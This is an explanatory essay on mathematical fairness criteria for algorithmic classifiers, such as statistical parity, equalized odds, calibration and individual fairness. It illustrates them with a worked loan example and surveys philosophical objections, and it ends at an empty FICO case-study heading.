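# Formal fairness criteria for algorithmic classification, and whether they capture the values at stake

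## What does it mean to ask whether a classifier is fair?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether algorithms that score and sort people do so fairly, and how to tell. Banks use such algorithms to decide who gets a loan, employers to shortlist applicants, and courts to decide whom to hold before trial. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, adds insurers who set individual premiums and welfare agencies that look for fraud. The subject draws on philosophy and law as well as computer science. Computer scientists have mainly contributed a set of mathematical conditions that a fair classifier is supposed to meet. A classifier is a rule that assigns each person to a category, such as "refuse the loan" or "grant it".

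*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) was an early and influential paper of this kind. The literature grew quickly after 2016, when journalists and the makers of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, drew opposite conclusions about its fairness from different statistics. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) criticized the resulting "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Some of the field's disagreements are about words, so it helps to go through the basic terms slowly.

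### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a bank has records of its old loans, which list some features of each borrower (income, existing debts, years at the current address) and whether the borrower defaulted. Default is the target, the outcome the bank wants to predict. A learning algorithm uses these records to find a formula that predicts the target from the features. Logistic regression, a common method, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best fit what happened to the old borrowers.

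The formula gives each new applicant a score, which the bank treats as a probability of default. Ideally, the score would equal the share of defaulters among everyone with exactly the applicant's features. But most combinations of features appear in real records once or never, so the formula has to estimate this share. Even an ideal score describes a group of people. About six in ten applicants with a score of 0.6 will default, but the score doesn't show which ones.

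The target a classifier predicts is always an outcome as someone recorded it, and sometimes it is only a proxy for the outcome of interest. Tools for criminal courts, for instance, predict rearrest because no one has a record of all crimes.

The bank turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold and refusing everyone above it. The right threshold is 0.5 if all mistakes are equally bad, which they rarely are. In an illustration from Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700. Lending to someone with default probability p then brings in 300(1 − p) − 700p dollars on average, which is positive only if p is below 0.3. The bank would expect to gain $100 by lending to an applicant with a score of 0.2 and to lose $300 by lending to one with a score of 0.6.

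The threshold is part of the bank's policy, not the prediction. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) therefore treats fairness as a property of the whole system, prediction and decision rule together. This seems right, because if a bank used the same scores to choose whom to offer free debt counselling, a person with a mistakenly high score would have much less to complain about.

Fairness questions usually concern groups, and the groups usually come from law. A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, on which discrimination is illegal or widely held to be wrong. In American lending the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which, as *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) summarises it, bars lenders from treating people worse at any stage of a loan because of their race, sex, age or certain other traits. The rules under the Act are currently in dispute.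 The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has eliminated or narrowed three of the protections in Regulation B, which implements it, and two organisations sued in October 2026. (The account comes from Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release by one of the groups representing the plaintiffs.)

### A loan example

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 loan applicants. Each applicant's score is either 0.6 or 0.2, and the bank refuses everyone who scores 0.6. "Positive" means "will default", so a false positive is someone the bank refuses who would have repaid, and a false negative is someone who gets a loan and defaults. A real bank never finds out what the people it refused would have done, but this example assumes that we know.

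| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6, refused | 750 | 250 |
| of whom would default | 450 | 150 |
| of whom would repay | 300 | 100 |
| Score 0.2, granted | 250 | 750 |
| of whom will default | 50 | 150 |
| of whom will repay | 200 | 600 |
| Base rate (share who default if given a loan) | 50% | 30% |
| Refusal rate | 75% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 = 60% | 100 of 700 = 14.3% |
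| False negative rate | 50 of 500 = 10% | 150 of 300 = 50% |
| Would-be defaulters among the refused | 60% | 60% |
| Defaulters among the granted | 20% | 20% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the target outcome, and in this example it differs between the groups for unspecified reasons. Past discrimination may have left group A with lower incomes and less savings, or the records may be skewed. Either explanation would matter to a moral judgment, but none of the three conditions below takes it into account.

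### Three conditions on groups

Write D = 1 for a refusal, Y = 1 for a default, R for the score and G for the group.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity or independence, requires each group to receive each decision at the same rate: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The bank violates it by refusing 75% of group A and 25% of group B. A looser version, which some writers connect with the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law, requires the lower approval rate to be at least four fifths of the higher. The bank fails this too, because group A's approval rate is a third of group B's.

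How much this failure matters depends on what one thinks of the base rates. A bank with perfect foresight would refuse the 500 future defaulters in group A and the 300 in group B, make no mistakes, and still violate statistical parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, treat this as a serious objection to the condition. They also repeat a complaint from Dwork and colleagues that parity can hold while a decision-maker selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Our bank could reach parity by refusing 750 members of group B at random, which would turn away about 525 people who would have repaid. Someone who thinks that both groups have an equal claim to credit, whatever their default rates, will find the second objection stronger than the first.

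Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, also known as separation. It requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1. The decision may vary with the group only to the extent that the target does. The bank with perfect foresight meets this criterion because all its error rates are zero. The bank in the table fails on both rates. It refuses 60% of the people in group A who would have repaid, compared with about 14% of those in group B, and it lends to 10% of the defaulters in group A, compared with 50% of those in group B.

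Equal opportunity, a weaker condition from the same paper, requires only that people who merit the good decision receive it at the same rate in each group. Among people who would repay, 40% in group A and 85.7% in group B get a loan, so this condition fails too. When "positive" means default, equal opportunity is equivalent to equal false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues count repayment as the positive outcome, which swaps the names of the two errors. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) call this inversion a frequent source of confusion.

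The standard false positive rate divides the number of false positives by the number of people *without* the outcome, here the 500 and the 700 who would repay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides by everyone the algorithm predicts will have the outcome. By that definition, the rates in the loan table would be 300 of 750 and 100 of 250, or 40% in both groups, and the table's most obvious inequality would disappear.

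Calibration within groups is a condition on the score. In every group, a fraction r of the people with score r must have the target outcome: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for every score r and group g. The score in the example meets this condition. Among people with a score of 0.6, 450 of 750 in group A and 150 of 250 in group B default, which is 60% in each group. Among people with a score of 0.2, 50 of 250 in group A and 150 of 750 in group B default, which is 20% in each. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain the appeal of calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score of 0.6 meant a higher risk in one group than in the other, a loan officer would have a reason to treat two applicants with that score differently based on their group.

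Calibration is the one that survives because ordinary training tends to produce it. Barocas and colleagues point out that this happens without any special effort, provided that the features include group membership or allow the algorithm to predict it. A bank that never considered fairness could easily end up with a table like this one. But training doesn't always produce calibration. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender and found that loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that these borrowers got relatively favourable prices. They traced the disparities to miscalibration in the lender's algorithm, which had no access to race or gender.

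### Leaving the protected attribute out

The first safeguard most people think of is withholding the attribute, as that lender did. The technical literature calls this fairness through unawareness. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of course notes from Stanford's MS&E 125, describes it as the "folk theory" of fair machine learning.

The loan table already shows one limit of leaving group membership out of a decision. The bank's rule uses only the score, and every number in the table could be the same even if the formula that produced the score didn't use group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues include the same feature in their mathematical model, where the rule for assigning scores cannot use group membership but can still be biased between groups.

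The other limit is that deleting a column seldom deletes the information, because other features encode it. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode reveals a lot about race, and lenders exploited this when they refused whole districts because of who lived there ("redlining"). Such a feature is called a proxy for the attribute. Many weak proxies together can also reveal the attribute. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One such feature barely helps in guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many. Suppose that the groups are equally large, that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that each feature's average differs between the groups by a tenth of a standard deviation. The best guess is then right 52% of the time with one feature,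 69% with a hundred, and 94% with a thousand.

Features that reveal a protected attribute are redundant encodings of it. If the attribute helps to predict the target, an algorithm that cannot use it directly will use the redundant encoding to reduce its errors, and the resulting classifier can be practically the same as one that uses the attribute itself. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. Dwork and colleagues mention an informal study that inferred whether a man was interested in men from the declared preferences of his male friends, so removing his own answer from his profile would have hidden very little.

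Removing a protected attribute from a classifier's inputs can also harm the people the removal was meant to protect. Some medicines work differently in patients of different ancestry, so a dosing rule that isn't allowed to consider ancestry can give some patients the wrong dose.

The textbook case against leaving the protected attribute out of a model ("unawareness") is a little too strong. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained pairs of models, with and without the attribute, on two sets of American census data and on Swiss unemployment records. Leaving it out never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and it narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions by 15 to 80%. In logistic regression, this happens because a weight on sex shifts every woman's score by the same amount, which moves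 many women near the threshold across it but improves accuracy very little.

Höltgen and Oliver also used the Swiss data to imitate an Austrian scheme that would deny costly job training to the people with the worst prospects. One type of model put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in that class when gender was an input, and 6.1% and 4.5% when it was not. Removing gender therefore closed more than half the gap, and the other features produced the rest. Höltgen and Oliver draw the modest conclusion that anyone who includes a protected attribute should have a good reason, and they deny that leaving it out is enough for fairness.

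Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes another possibility that neither unawareness nor statistical parity rules out. A model can penalise a group through one feature and favour it through another, so that the effects cancel out across the group while the model still judges individual members by a different logic from everyone else.

### What people complain of

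Someone in group A who would have repaid a loan, but was among the 300 such people the bank refused, could object on several grounds. She might appeal to equal treatment and say that the bank should judge her by the same standard as anyone else. She might say that she deserves the loan because she is reliable, or that people who are equally able to repay should have an equal opportunity to borrow. She might object to inaccuracy, since the bank misjudged her and perhaps could have done better with more careful data. She might also object to a lack of due process, because nobody gave her reasons or a chance to contest the score. And if group A is poorer because earlier lenders shut it out, she might think that the bank owes the group some repair and should not continue the harm. If the same standard means the same threshold on a calibrated score, the bank has a decent answer to the complaint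 about equal treatment, but a much worse one to the complaint about equal opportunity.

These complaints are of two kinds, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished in 1974. He took justice to consist in "giving a person his due", and observed that working out what someone is due sometimes requires looking at how others fare and sometimes doesn't. "Reliable people in my group face refusal four times as often as reliable people in yours" is a comparative complaint. "You refused me by mistake, and nobody would tell me why" is non-comparative, and would have the same force if she were the only applicant. If the bank started refusing 60% of the reliable applicants in group B as well, only the non-comparative complaint would still apply.

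Some writers reserve "fairness" for comparative complaints and put the rest under "justice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers both kinds of complaint and compares them to the equal protection and due process clauses of the US Constitution. The textbook by Barocas and colleagues makes a similar division, with one chapter on individuals' objections to a decision-making scheme and another, *Relative notions of fairness*, on why differences between groups should matter.

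Statistical parity and equalized odds are purely comparative. They require certain rates to match across groups, whatever those rates are. Calibration within groups also sets an absolute standard, because each score must match the actual frequency of the outcome. If 70% of the people who scored 0.6 defaulted in both groups, the scores would violate calibration, even though neither group could complain of being treated worse than the other.

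Even among comparative complaints, the maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not settle which condition to prefer. A defender of calibration can say that people with the same score are alike and should face the same risk of default whatever their group, while a defender of equalized odds can say that people who would repay are alike and should face the same chance of refusal. Dwork and colleagues applied the maxim to pairs of individuals, requiring that any two people who are similar for the task at hand be treated similarly.

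## What does it take to treat similar people similarly?

Dwork and colleagues had online advertising in mind. In 2010 the Wall Street Journal described a tracking network that used website visitors' browsing, shopping and location to sort them into 66 market segments. The card issuer Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show a visitor first. A company using such segments could steer members of a minority towards worse cards without asking anyone's race. Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on trusting the company. Someone outside the company would decide which people count as similar, and the company could pursue its own interests as long as it treated similar people similarly.

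### The Lipschitz condition

A randomized classifier M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the possible outcomes, such as a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal, and then draws the outcome at random. A similarity metric d gives every pair of people a number d(x, y) for how different they are for the purposes of the decision. The metric is specific to the task, since two people can be alike as borrowers and very unlike as surgeons. If D measures the distance between two probability distributions, the classifier is individually fair when

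D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It keeps the treatment of two people at least as close together as the people themselves.

The simpler choice for D is statistical distance, ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over the outcomes a. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, this is the difference between two people's chances of approval.

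A bank wants to approve x and refuse y, where d(x, y) = 0.1. That would put their chances of approval 100 percentage points apart, but the condition allows only 10. The bank can comply by raising y's chance to 90%, lowering x's to 10%, or doing some of each, such as approving x 55% of the time and y 45%. The condition doesn't favour any of these, so the bank will choose the most profitable. Suppose x has a score of 0.2 and y a score of 0.6, so that, as before, lending to x gains $100 on average and lending to y loses $300. (A regulator might still place them 0.1 apart if it distrusts the records behind y's score.) The bank does best by approving x 10% of the time and never approving y, for an expected gain of $10. Approving x always and y 90% of the time would lose it $170 on average. If y's score were 0.31, lending to y would lose only $10 on average, and the bank would instead approve x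 always and y 90% of the time.

With more people, the same calculation means choosing the distributions that minimise the vendor's average expected loss while satisfying the Lipschitz condition for every pair. This optimisation problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It always has a solution, because giving everyone the same distribution satisfies every constraint. The 2,000 applicants in the loan table make about two million pairs, so the program can still be large.

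Randomness lets a rule distinguish between people without treating similar people very differently. If applicants are lined up from very poor prospects to excellent ones, each almost identical to the next, a non-random rule that approves some and refuses others has to give two nearly identical people opposite decisions somewhere along the line. A random rule can instead raise the probability of approval gradually. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) note more generally, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, that if people vary continuously, the only non-random rules that satisfy the condition treat everyone the same. An ordinary cut-off score therefore breaks the condition, and so, on a natural choice of metric, does a minimum driving age.

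Randomness also has a drawback, because two applicants with the same 50% chance of a loan are treated equally under the condition even when only one gets it. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) relays a puzzle from Cynthia Dwork about a judge with ten people to sentence and five prison beds. Drawing lots for the beds seems unacceptable, yet people tolerate a judge who hears the cases in random order, imprisons the first five and releases the rest because the prison is full. So people may not always mean equal chances when they talk about equal treatment.

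Dwork and colleagues also offer a stricter choice for D, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's chances of the same outcome. At d(x, y) = 0.1, no outcome may be more than about 1.105 times as likely for one person as for the other. If x has a 50% chance of approval, y must have at least 45.2%. The bank's favourite option, 10% and nothing, is not allowed. Using ratios matters when the outcome is rare, because statistical distance would let a college give one applicant an 11% chance of a scholarship and a near-identical applicant 1%. With ratios, the metric can also exceed 1, so a regulator can place very different people far apart and leave their treatment almost unconstrained.

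A practical advantage of the condition is that two people are enough to prove a violation, whereas a complaint about unequal error rates requires figures for whole groups. But Ben-David and colleagues object that the proof doesn't show which of the two people the classifier has mistreated. They think a useful criterion of individual fairness should also identify the victim.

### What happens to groups

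Statistical parity can hold while individuals fare badly, and Dwork and colleagues give three examples. In the first, the most able students in group S go into engineering and the less able into finance, while the reverse is true outside S. An employer looking for talent who hires finance graduates from both groups at equal rates will get the weaker students from S and the best from outside it. In the second, an employer interviews the right number of minority candidates but deliberately picks weak ones, to build up a bad record for the group. In the third, an advertiser shows a product to members of S who are likely to want it and to people outside S who are not. The same share of each group sees the advertisement, but nearly everyone who clicks on it belongs to S.

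A good metric rules out the interview trick because it places a strong candidate from S close to a strong candidate from outside it, so the employer has to give them nearly the same chance.

The earthmover distance can be used to find how large a gap between groups the condition still allows. It treats group S as heaps of earth, each lying where that share of the group lies in the metric, and group T as the arrangement to be built from them. Moving part of a heap takes work equal to the amount moved times the distance, and the earthmover distance is the least total work needed to turn S into T. Dwork and colleagues proved that when D is statistical distance, and d obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1, the largest gap between the groups that a fair classifier can produce is exactly the earthmover distance between them.

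Put everyone in T at one point, half of S at the same point, and the other half of S 0.4 away. Turning S into T means moving half the group a distance of 0.4, which costs 0.2, so the gap can reach 20 points. A classifier reaches it by approving people at the shared point 70% of the time and the others 30% of the time, which gives T an approval rate of 70% and S a rate of 50%. It can't go further, because half of S must get exactly what T gets and the other half can fall at most 40 points short. (For the stricter, ratio-based distance, the theorem gives only an upper limit. The true maximum here is about 10 points.)

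The loan table is a similar example if the metric is the difference between two applicants' scores. Moving half of group A from 0.6 to 0.2 would give it the same distribution of scores as group B, and the average change across the group would be 0.2. Treating similar applicants similarly therefore allows the groups' refusal rates to differ by at most 20 points, but the bank's differ by 50.

The theorem is less reassuring when the groups lie far apart. In another of the paper's examples, S makes up a tenth of the population, and a metric based on something like credit scores splits everyone into two clusters. Of every 1,000 people, the low cluster holds 90 of the 100 members of S and 90 of the 900 others. A lender shows the high cluster a better offer. Without parity, a lender hostile to S can replace the low cluster's offer with an insulting one, which drives away 90% of S and only 10% of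 everyone else. If parity is required along with the Lipschitz condition, the lender must show most of S the better offer. The 90 others in the low cluster must then see it too, because they are close to those members of S, and the lender ends up having to treat everyone alike, whatever their credit.

Dwork and colleagues call their solution "fair affirmative action". It requires parity, keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between them. A first program gives every member of S a set of counterparts in T (strictly, a probability distribution over T). Similar members of S get similar counterparts, S as a whole covers T evenly, and the total distance between people and their counterparts is as small as possible. A second program finds the best fair classifier for T, taking losses on S into account, and each member of S is then treated like her counterparts. Parity follows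 because S covers T evenly. The lender can't reach it by favouring the weakest members of S, because the first program still takes the distances between the groups into account. The paper also mentions the more direct option of adjusting the metric itself, on the ground that it understates the potential of people who had fewer resources.

Much of this mathematics is close to differential privacy, a standard for answering questions about a database without exposing anyone in it. The standard requires that adding or removing one person's record barely change the probability of any answer. The Lipschitz condition becomes differential privacy if databases take the place of people, the distance between two databases is a small constant times the number of records in which they differ, and D is the ratio-based distance. Dwork and colleagues used this link to borrow a method from privacy research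 that is faster than the linear program and works well when the metric has few effective dimensions. But a fair classifier does not necessarily protect privacy. Dwork and colleagues point out that an advertiser bound by statistical parity for people with HIV could still target those among them who have AIDS.

### Where the metric comes from

All of this takes the similarity metric d as given. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the availability of such a metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, the metric would capture who is truly similar to whom. Otherwise, it should be society's best current approximation, and it should be public and open to revision. They expect that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Lenders and colleges already use metrics of a sort, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and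 test results, and Dwork and colleagues want these published.

*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people "an essentially contested construct" and criticizes papers on individual fairness for playing this down. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) observes that comparing credit scores looks objective but may carry past discrimination into the similarity metric. Even a regulator with firm views on who is similar could not write down a similarity score for every pair of people in a country.

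Most later work therefore tries to recover the metric from human judgments, in the hope that people can recognise similarity even if they can't define it. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) gives the example of a recruiter who knows that a machine learning researcher with many citations and a programming languages researcher with fewer are equally deserving.

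Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field. Few people can give consistent exact distances, but it is easier to judge whether a is closer to b or to c. Ilvento's method picks one representative person r and uses these comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from r. The arbiter then supplies numerical distances from r for a few people along the sorted list. The difference between two people's distances from r never exceeds the true distance between them, so a classifier that satisfies the fairness condition using this difference also satisfies it for the real metric. For 1,000 people, the method needs on the order of 10,000 comparisons and perhaps a few dozen numerical distances, while a full table would need almost 500,000 distances.

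Underestimates do restrict the vendor. If two people are equally far from r, the method estimates the distance between them as zero, although they may be very different, and the vendor must then treat them identically. Using several representatives and taking the largest estimate for each pair reduces the problem. The main results assume that the arbiter is consistent and never changes her mind, and that if there are several arbiters, they all agree. A relaxed version allows some error in the numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

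Kim and colleagues ask experts how far apart the two people are in each of a small random sample of pairs, rather than trying to learn the whole metric. They require only that similar *subpopulations* receive similar treatment on average. If these subpopulations were just the usual protected groups, and one group had better credit on average, a classifier could favour all of its members, including the unqualified ones, over the qualified members of the other group. So the method checks a very large collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that a short decision tree can pick out. The number of expert judgments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the collection. But because the guarantee is about averages, a few pairs in a set of similar pairs may get different treatment, even though most will be treated similarly.

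Other methods ask judges only to flag unfair decisions. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes these as metric learning combined with enforcement, which seems right, since the judges must be applying some standard of similarity.

The problem was still open in 2026. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, blame the missing metric for the fact that individual fairness is not widely used. Their method uses only the easy comparisons and tolerates wrong answers, on the assumption that experts make more mistakes when the two distances are nearly equal. The method also assumes that the metric is a weighted distance between people's features, and they proved that the estimated weights then converge on the true ones as the data grow. In their experiments, classifiers trained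 on the estimated metric were almost exactly as fair, measured by the true metric, as those trained on the true metric. However, the researchers generated that metric at random and simulated more than 800,000 answers about 120 artificial individuals, far more answers than real experts could give.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 Americans 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal records. A model had classed one defendant in each pair as low risk and the other as high risk, and the participants said whether the difference was fair. Some saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. In every version, between 54% and 58% of the answers were "fair", with no significant differences between versions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that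 the similarity metric include age and sex but not race, though this must rest more on legal arguments and participants' written comments than on the ratings. More than half the time, participants thought it fair to put two defendants with nearly the same record in opposite classes, so either they didn't find the defendants similar or they didn't accept that similar people should be treated similarly.

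Nguyen and colleagues also report that no American statute or regulation has yet put individual fairness into practice. Equalized odds avoids the difficulty because it needs only recorded outcomes and group membership.

### How much the metric has to carry

Even a regulator with a complete metric would face objections. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) compares two universities. One uses an algorithm that has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for unequal access to preparation, so that a Black applicant's 1250 counts as close to a white applicant's 1400. Each university can define a metric under which it treats similar applicants similarly, so the moral difference between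 them lies entirely in the choice of d. Ben-David and colleagues say that the condition "outsources" the problem of defining fairness. In the extreme case, when D is statistical distance, a metric that puts every two people at distance 1 permits any treatment. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) proves that the criterion can be manipulated when the algorithm predicts scores, even though it is supposed to resist manipulation.

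Dwork and colleagues could accept most of this, since they say their method works with any metric, correct or not. A defender can add that the metric records people's judgments about fairness and that the condition then detects decisions that contradict them. Fleisher grants that this is useful but denies that it is a definition of fairness, and he seems right about both. Publishing the metric would at least force the first university to state that it counts race against applicants.

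An algorithm can also treat similar people similarly by treating everyone badly. Fleisher imagines a college that rejects every applicant, and a court tool whose makers raise every defendant's risk score by the same large amount. Both satisfy the condition. Those who reserve "fairness" for comparative complaints, as Ben-David and colleagues do, can reply that these wrongs are of another kind. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant who called the college unfair would not be misusing the word. He adds that if fairness is this narrow, satisfying it tells us less about whether an algorithm is morally acceptable. The second point is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on what the word means. A college has its own reasons not to reject everyone, and the vendor's loss function ought to reflect them. But following a loss function doesn't always prevent bad treatment, since the bank that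 approved x one time in ten was following its own.

A metric learned from people can inherit their biases. Olson and colleagues treat wrong answers as random errors, which average out over enough answers. Ilvento requires an arbiter free of explicit bias, but Fleisher points to decades of psychological research on biases that people don't know they have. If most arbiters share a bias, averaging their answers preserves it, and the metric then records a prejudice about defendants as if it were a fact about them. Fleisher recommends checking individual fairness against group criteria, since figures for whole groups can reveal a bias that no single comparison would show.

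Fleisher's last objection is that some decisions cannot have a metric. Suppose a committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades, and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320, but the committee still can't choose. If indecision means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, then Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is after it. But Claire is clearly closer to the ideal after the retake than before, and no set of numbers can satisfy all three conditions. Fleisher concludes that the values involved have no common measure.

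The objection's logic is sound, but it may matter little in practice in this case. A metric that is off by the equivalent of 20 SAT points would shift anyone's chance of admission only slightly, and Ilvento's result means that a cautious regulator can use the lower of two plausible distances. The objection has more force when the committee would stay undecided even after a much larger improvement. Fleisher suggests ranking people by similarity instead of assigning numbers, but concedes that a ranking would constrain decisions less.

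### Individual fairness against group fairness

Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the two aims do not conflict in principle, although many papers treat them as competing and look for the best trade-off. Suppose a college believes that adversity costs applicants from one group 100 points on the SAT. It can act on this belief by requiring statistical parity, or by using a metric that counts a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. If it believes instead that the gap reflects the applicants' own choices, it can use raw scores as the metric, or require calibration within groups. Parity conflicts with the raw metric, but so does the adjusted metric, and both disputes are over what explains the gap.

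The earthmover theorem gives Binns some support. If the adjustment brings the two groups close together, the Lipschitz condition by itself guarantees something near parity. But parity and the Lipschitz condition can still conflict when the reason for wanting parity has nothing to do with what caused the gap. A medical school might accept that raw scores show who is similar to whom and still want parity, because it hopes to train doctors from every community it serves. It would be in the same position as the lender with two clusters of customers, who could satisfy both requirements only by ignoring credit altogether.

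Binns also doubts that individual fairness treats people as individuals in the sense lawyers often intend, which is to judge each case on its own facts and not by generalising from others. A classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition still gives two applicants with the same recorded features the same chance, based on what earlier people with those features did. If one of them missed a payment because she was in hospital, and the form doesn't record the reason, her score can't take it into account. Binns suggests that if people want this kind of attention, that may be a reason not to use machine learning for the decision at all.

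## How can a classifier be made to err equally often in each group?

Equalized odds requires no judgment about which people are similar. A bank that knows its applicants' groups and which past borrowers repaid can check whether its error rates match across groups. If they don't, it can adjust its decisions until they do. Hardt and colleagues proposed the criterion and a method for making this adjustment.

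### Why compare error rates?

They object that statistical parity forbids perfect accuracy when base rates differ and permits careless selection in one group. They add that the carelessness need not be deliberate. A bank with few past borrowers from a minority has little data on that group, so it may approve the required share of applicants but choose them almost at random. Equalized odds rules this out, and a classifier that makes no mistakes always satisfies it.

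A comparison of error rates depends on the underlying records, so Hardt and colleagues advise choosing a reliable target. They treat a violation of the criterion as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. They are equally cautious about taking satisfaction of the criterion as proof of fairness, because it uses only the statistics of targets, decisions and groups, and they prove that two situations with very different causes can produce identical statistics.

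### Adjusting the decisions after training

The method, which computer scientists call post-processing, does not change the trained model. It uses the applicant's score and group to make a new decision, sometimes using a random draw as well.

The first step is to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. Each threshold on the score gives a false positive rate (the share of reliable applicants the bank refuses) and a true positive rate (the share of future defaulters it refuses). The curve plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. It runs from (0, 0), where the bank refuses nobody, to (100%, 100%), where it refuses everybody. The loan example has only two scores, so each group has one point in between, (60%, 90%) for group A and (14.3%, 50%) for group B.

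The bank can also choose at random between two thresholds for each applicant in a group. Its error rates for that group then fall on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the group's curve. The bank can therefore reach any point between the diagonal, which represents pure guessing, and the group's curve with its corners joined by straight lines.

Equalized odds holds when both groups are at the same point, so the bank must choose a point in both regions. The best such points are on the upper left edge of the overlap. In the loan example, the two edges cross at a false positive rate of 45.5% and a true positive rate of 68.2%. To reach that point, the bank approves about 24% of group A's high scorers at random and refuses about 36% of group B's low scorers at random.

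| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 750 | 568 | 250 | 523 |
| Reliable applicants refused | 300 (60%) | 227 (45.5%) | 100 (14.3%) | 318 (45.5%) |
| Defaulters granted a loan | 50 (10%) | 159 (31.8%) | 150 (50%) | 95 (31.8%) |
| Would-be defaulters among the refused | 60% | 60% | 60% | 39% |

The total number of mistakes rises from 600 to 800. Refused applicants in the two groups also no longer have the same risk of default, which is now 60% in group A and 39% in group B. This loss is typical, because calibration and equal error rates can hold together only in special cases.

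The crossing point and approving everyone both produce exactly 800 mistakes, so a bank that counted all mistakes equally would have no reason to prefer the crossing point. But with the earlier gain of $300 on a repaid loan and loss of $700 on a default, the bank made $100,000 before the correction and makes about $18,200 after it. Refusing everyone would earn nothing and approving everyone would lose $200,000, so the crossing point is the best the bank can do while keeping error rates equal.

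Equal opportunity costs the bank less, since it requires only equal false positive rates here, where "positive" means default. At the same prices, the most profitable way to comply is to leave group A unchanged and refuse 400 of group B's 750 low scorers at random. The bank then refuses 60% of reliable applicants in both groups and makes $60,000, but nobody in group A gains anything. If all mistakes cost the same, the cheapest way to comply would instead be to leave group B unchanged and approve about 76% of group A's high scorers.

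### Who bears the cost of uncertainty?

Hardt and colleagues claim that their criteria move the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision-maker. A lender that only wants profit may not think it worthwhile to learn how to assess a small group, and reliable members of that group then lose out. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve reliable people at the same rate in every group, so poor predictions reduce its own profit, and unlike the applicants, it can improve them by collecting better data. Equalized odds strengthens this incentive because it limits the lender in every group to the error rates it can achieve in the group it predicts worst.

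The loan example supports only part of this claim. The bank does lose most of its profit, but the number of reliable applicants it refuses also rises from 100 to 318 in group B, while falling by only 73 in group A. The incentive to improve predictions is also uneven. Data that predicted group A perfectly would earn the bank an extra $125,000 without any constraint, but only about $10,000 under equalized odds, because the bank would have to deliberately match group B's error rates in group A. The large gain comes from improving predictions in both groups. The argument is most convincing for a small group that a lender would otherwise ignore, because the lender's loss from predicting that group badly no longer shrinks with the group's size.

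### The FICO case study

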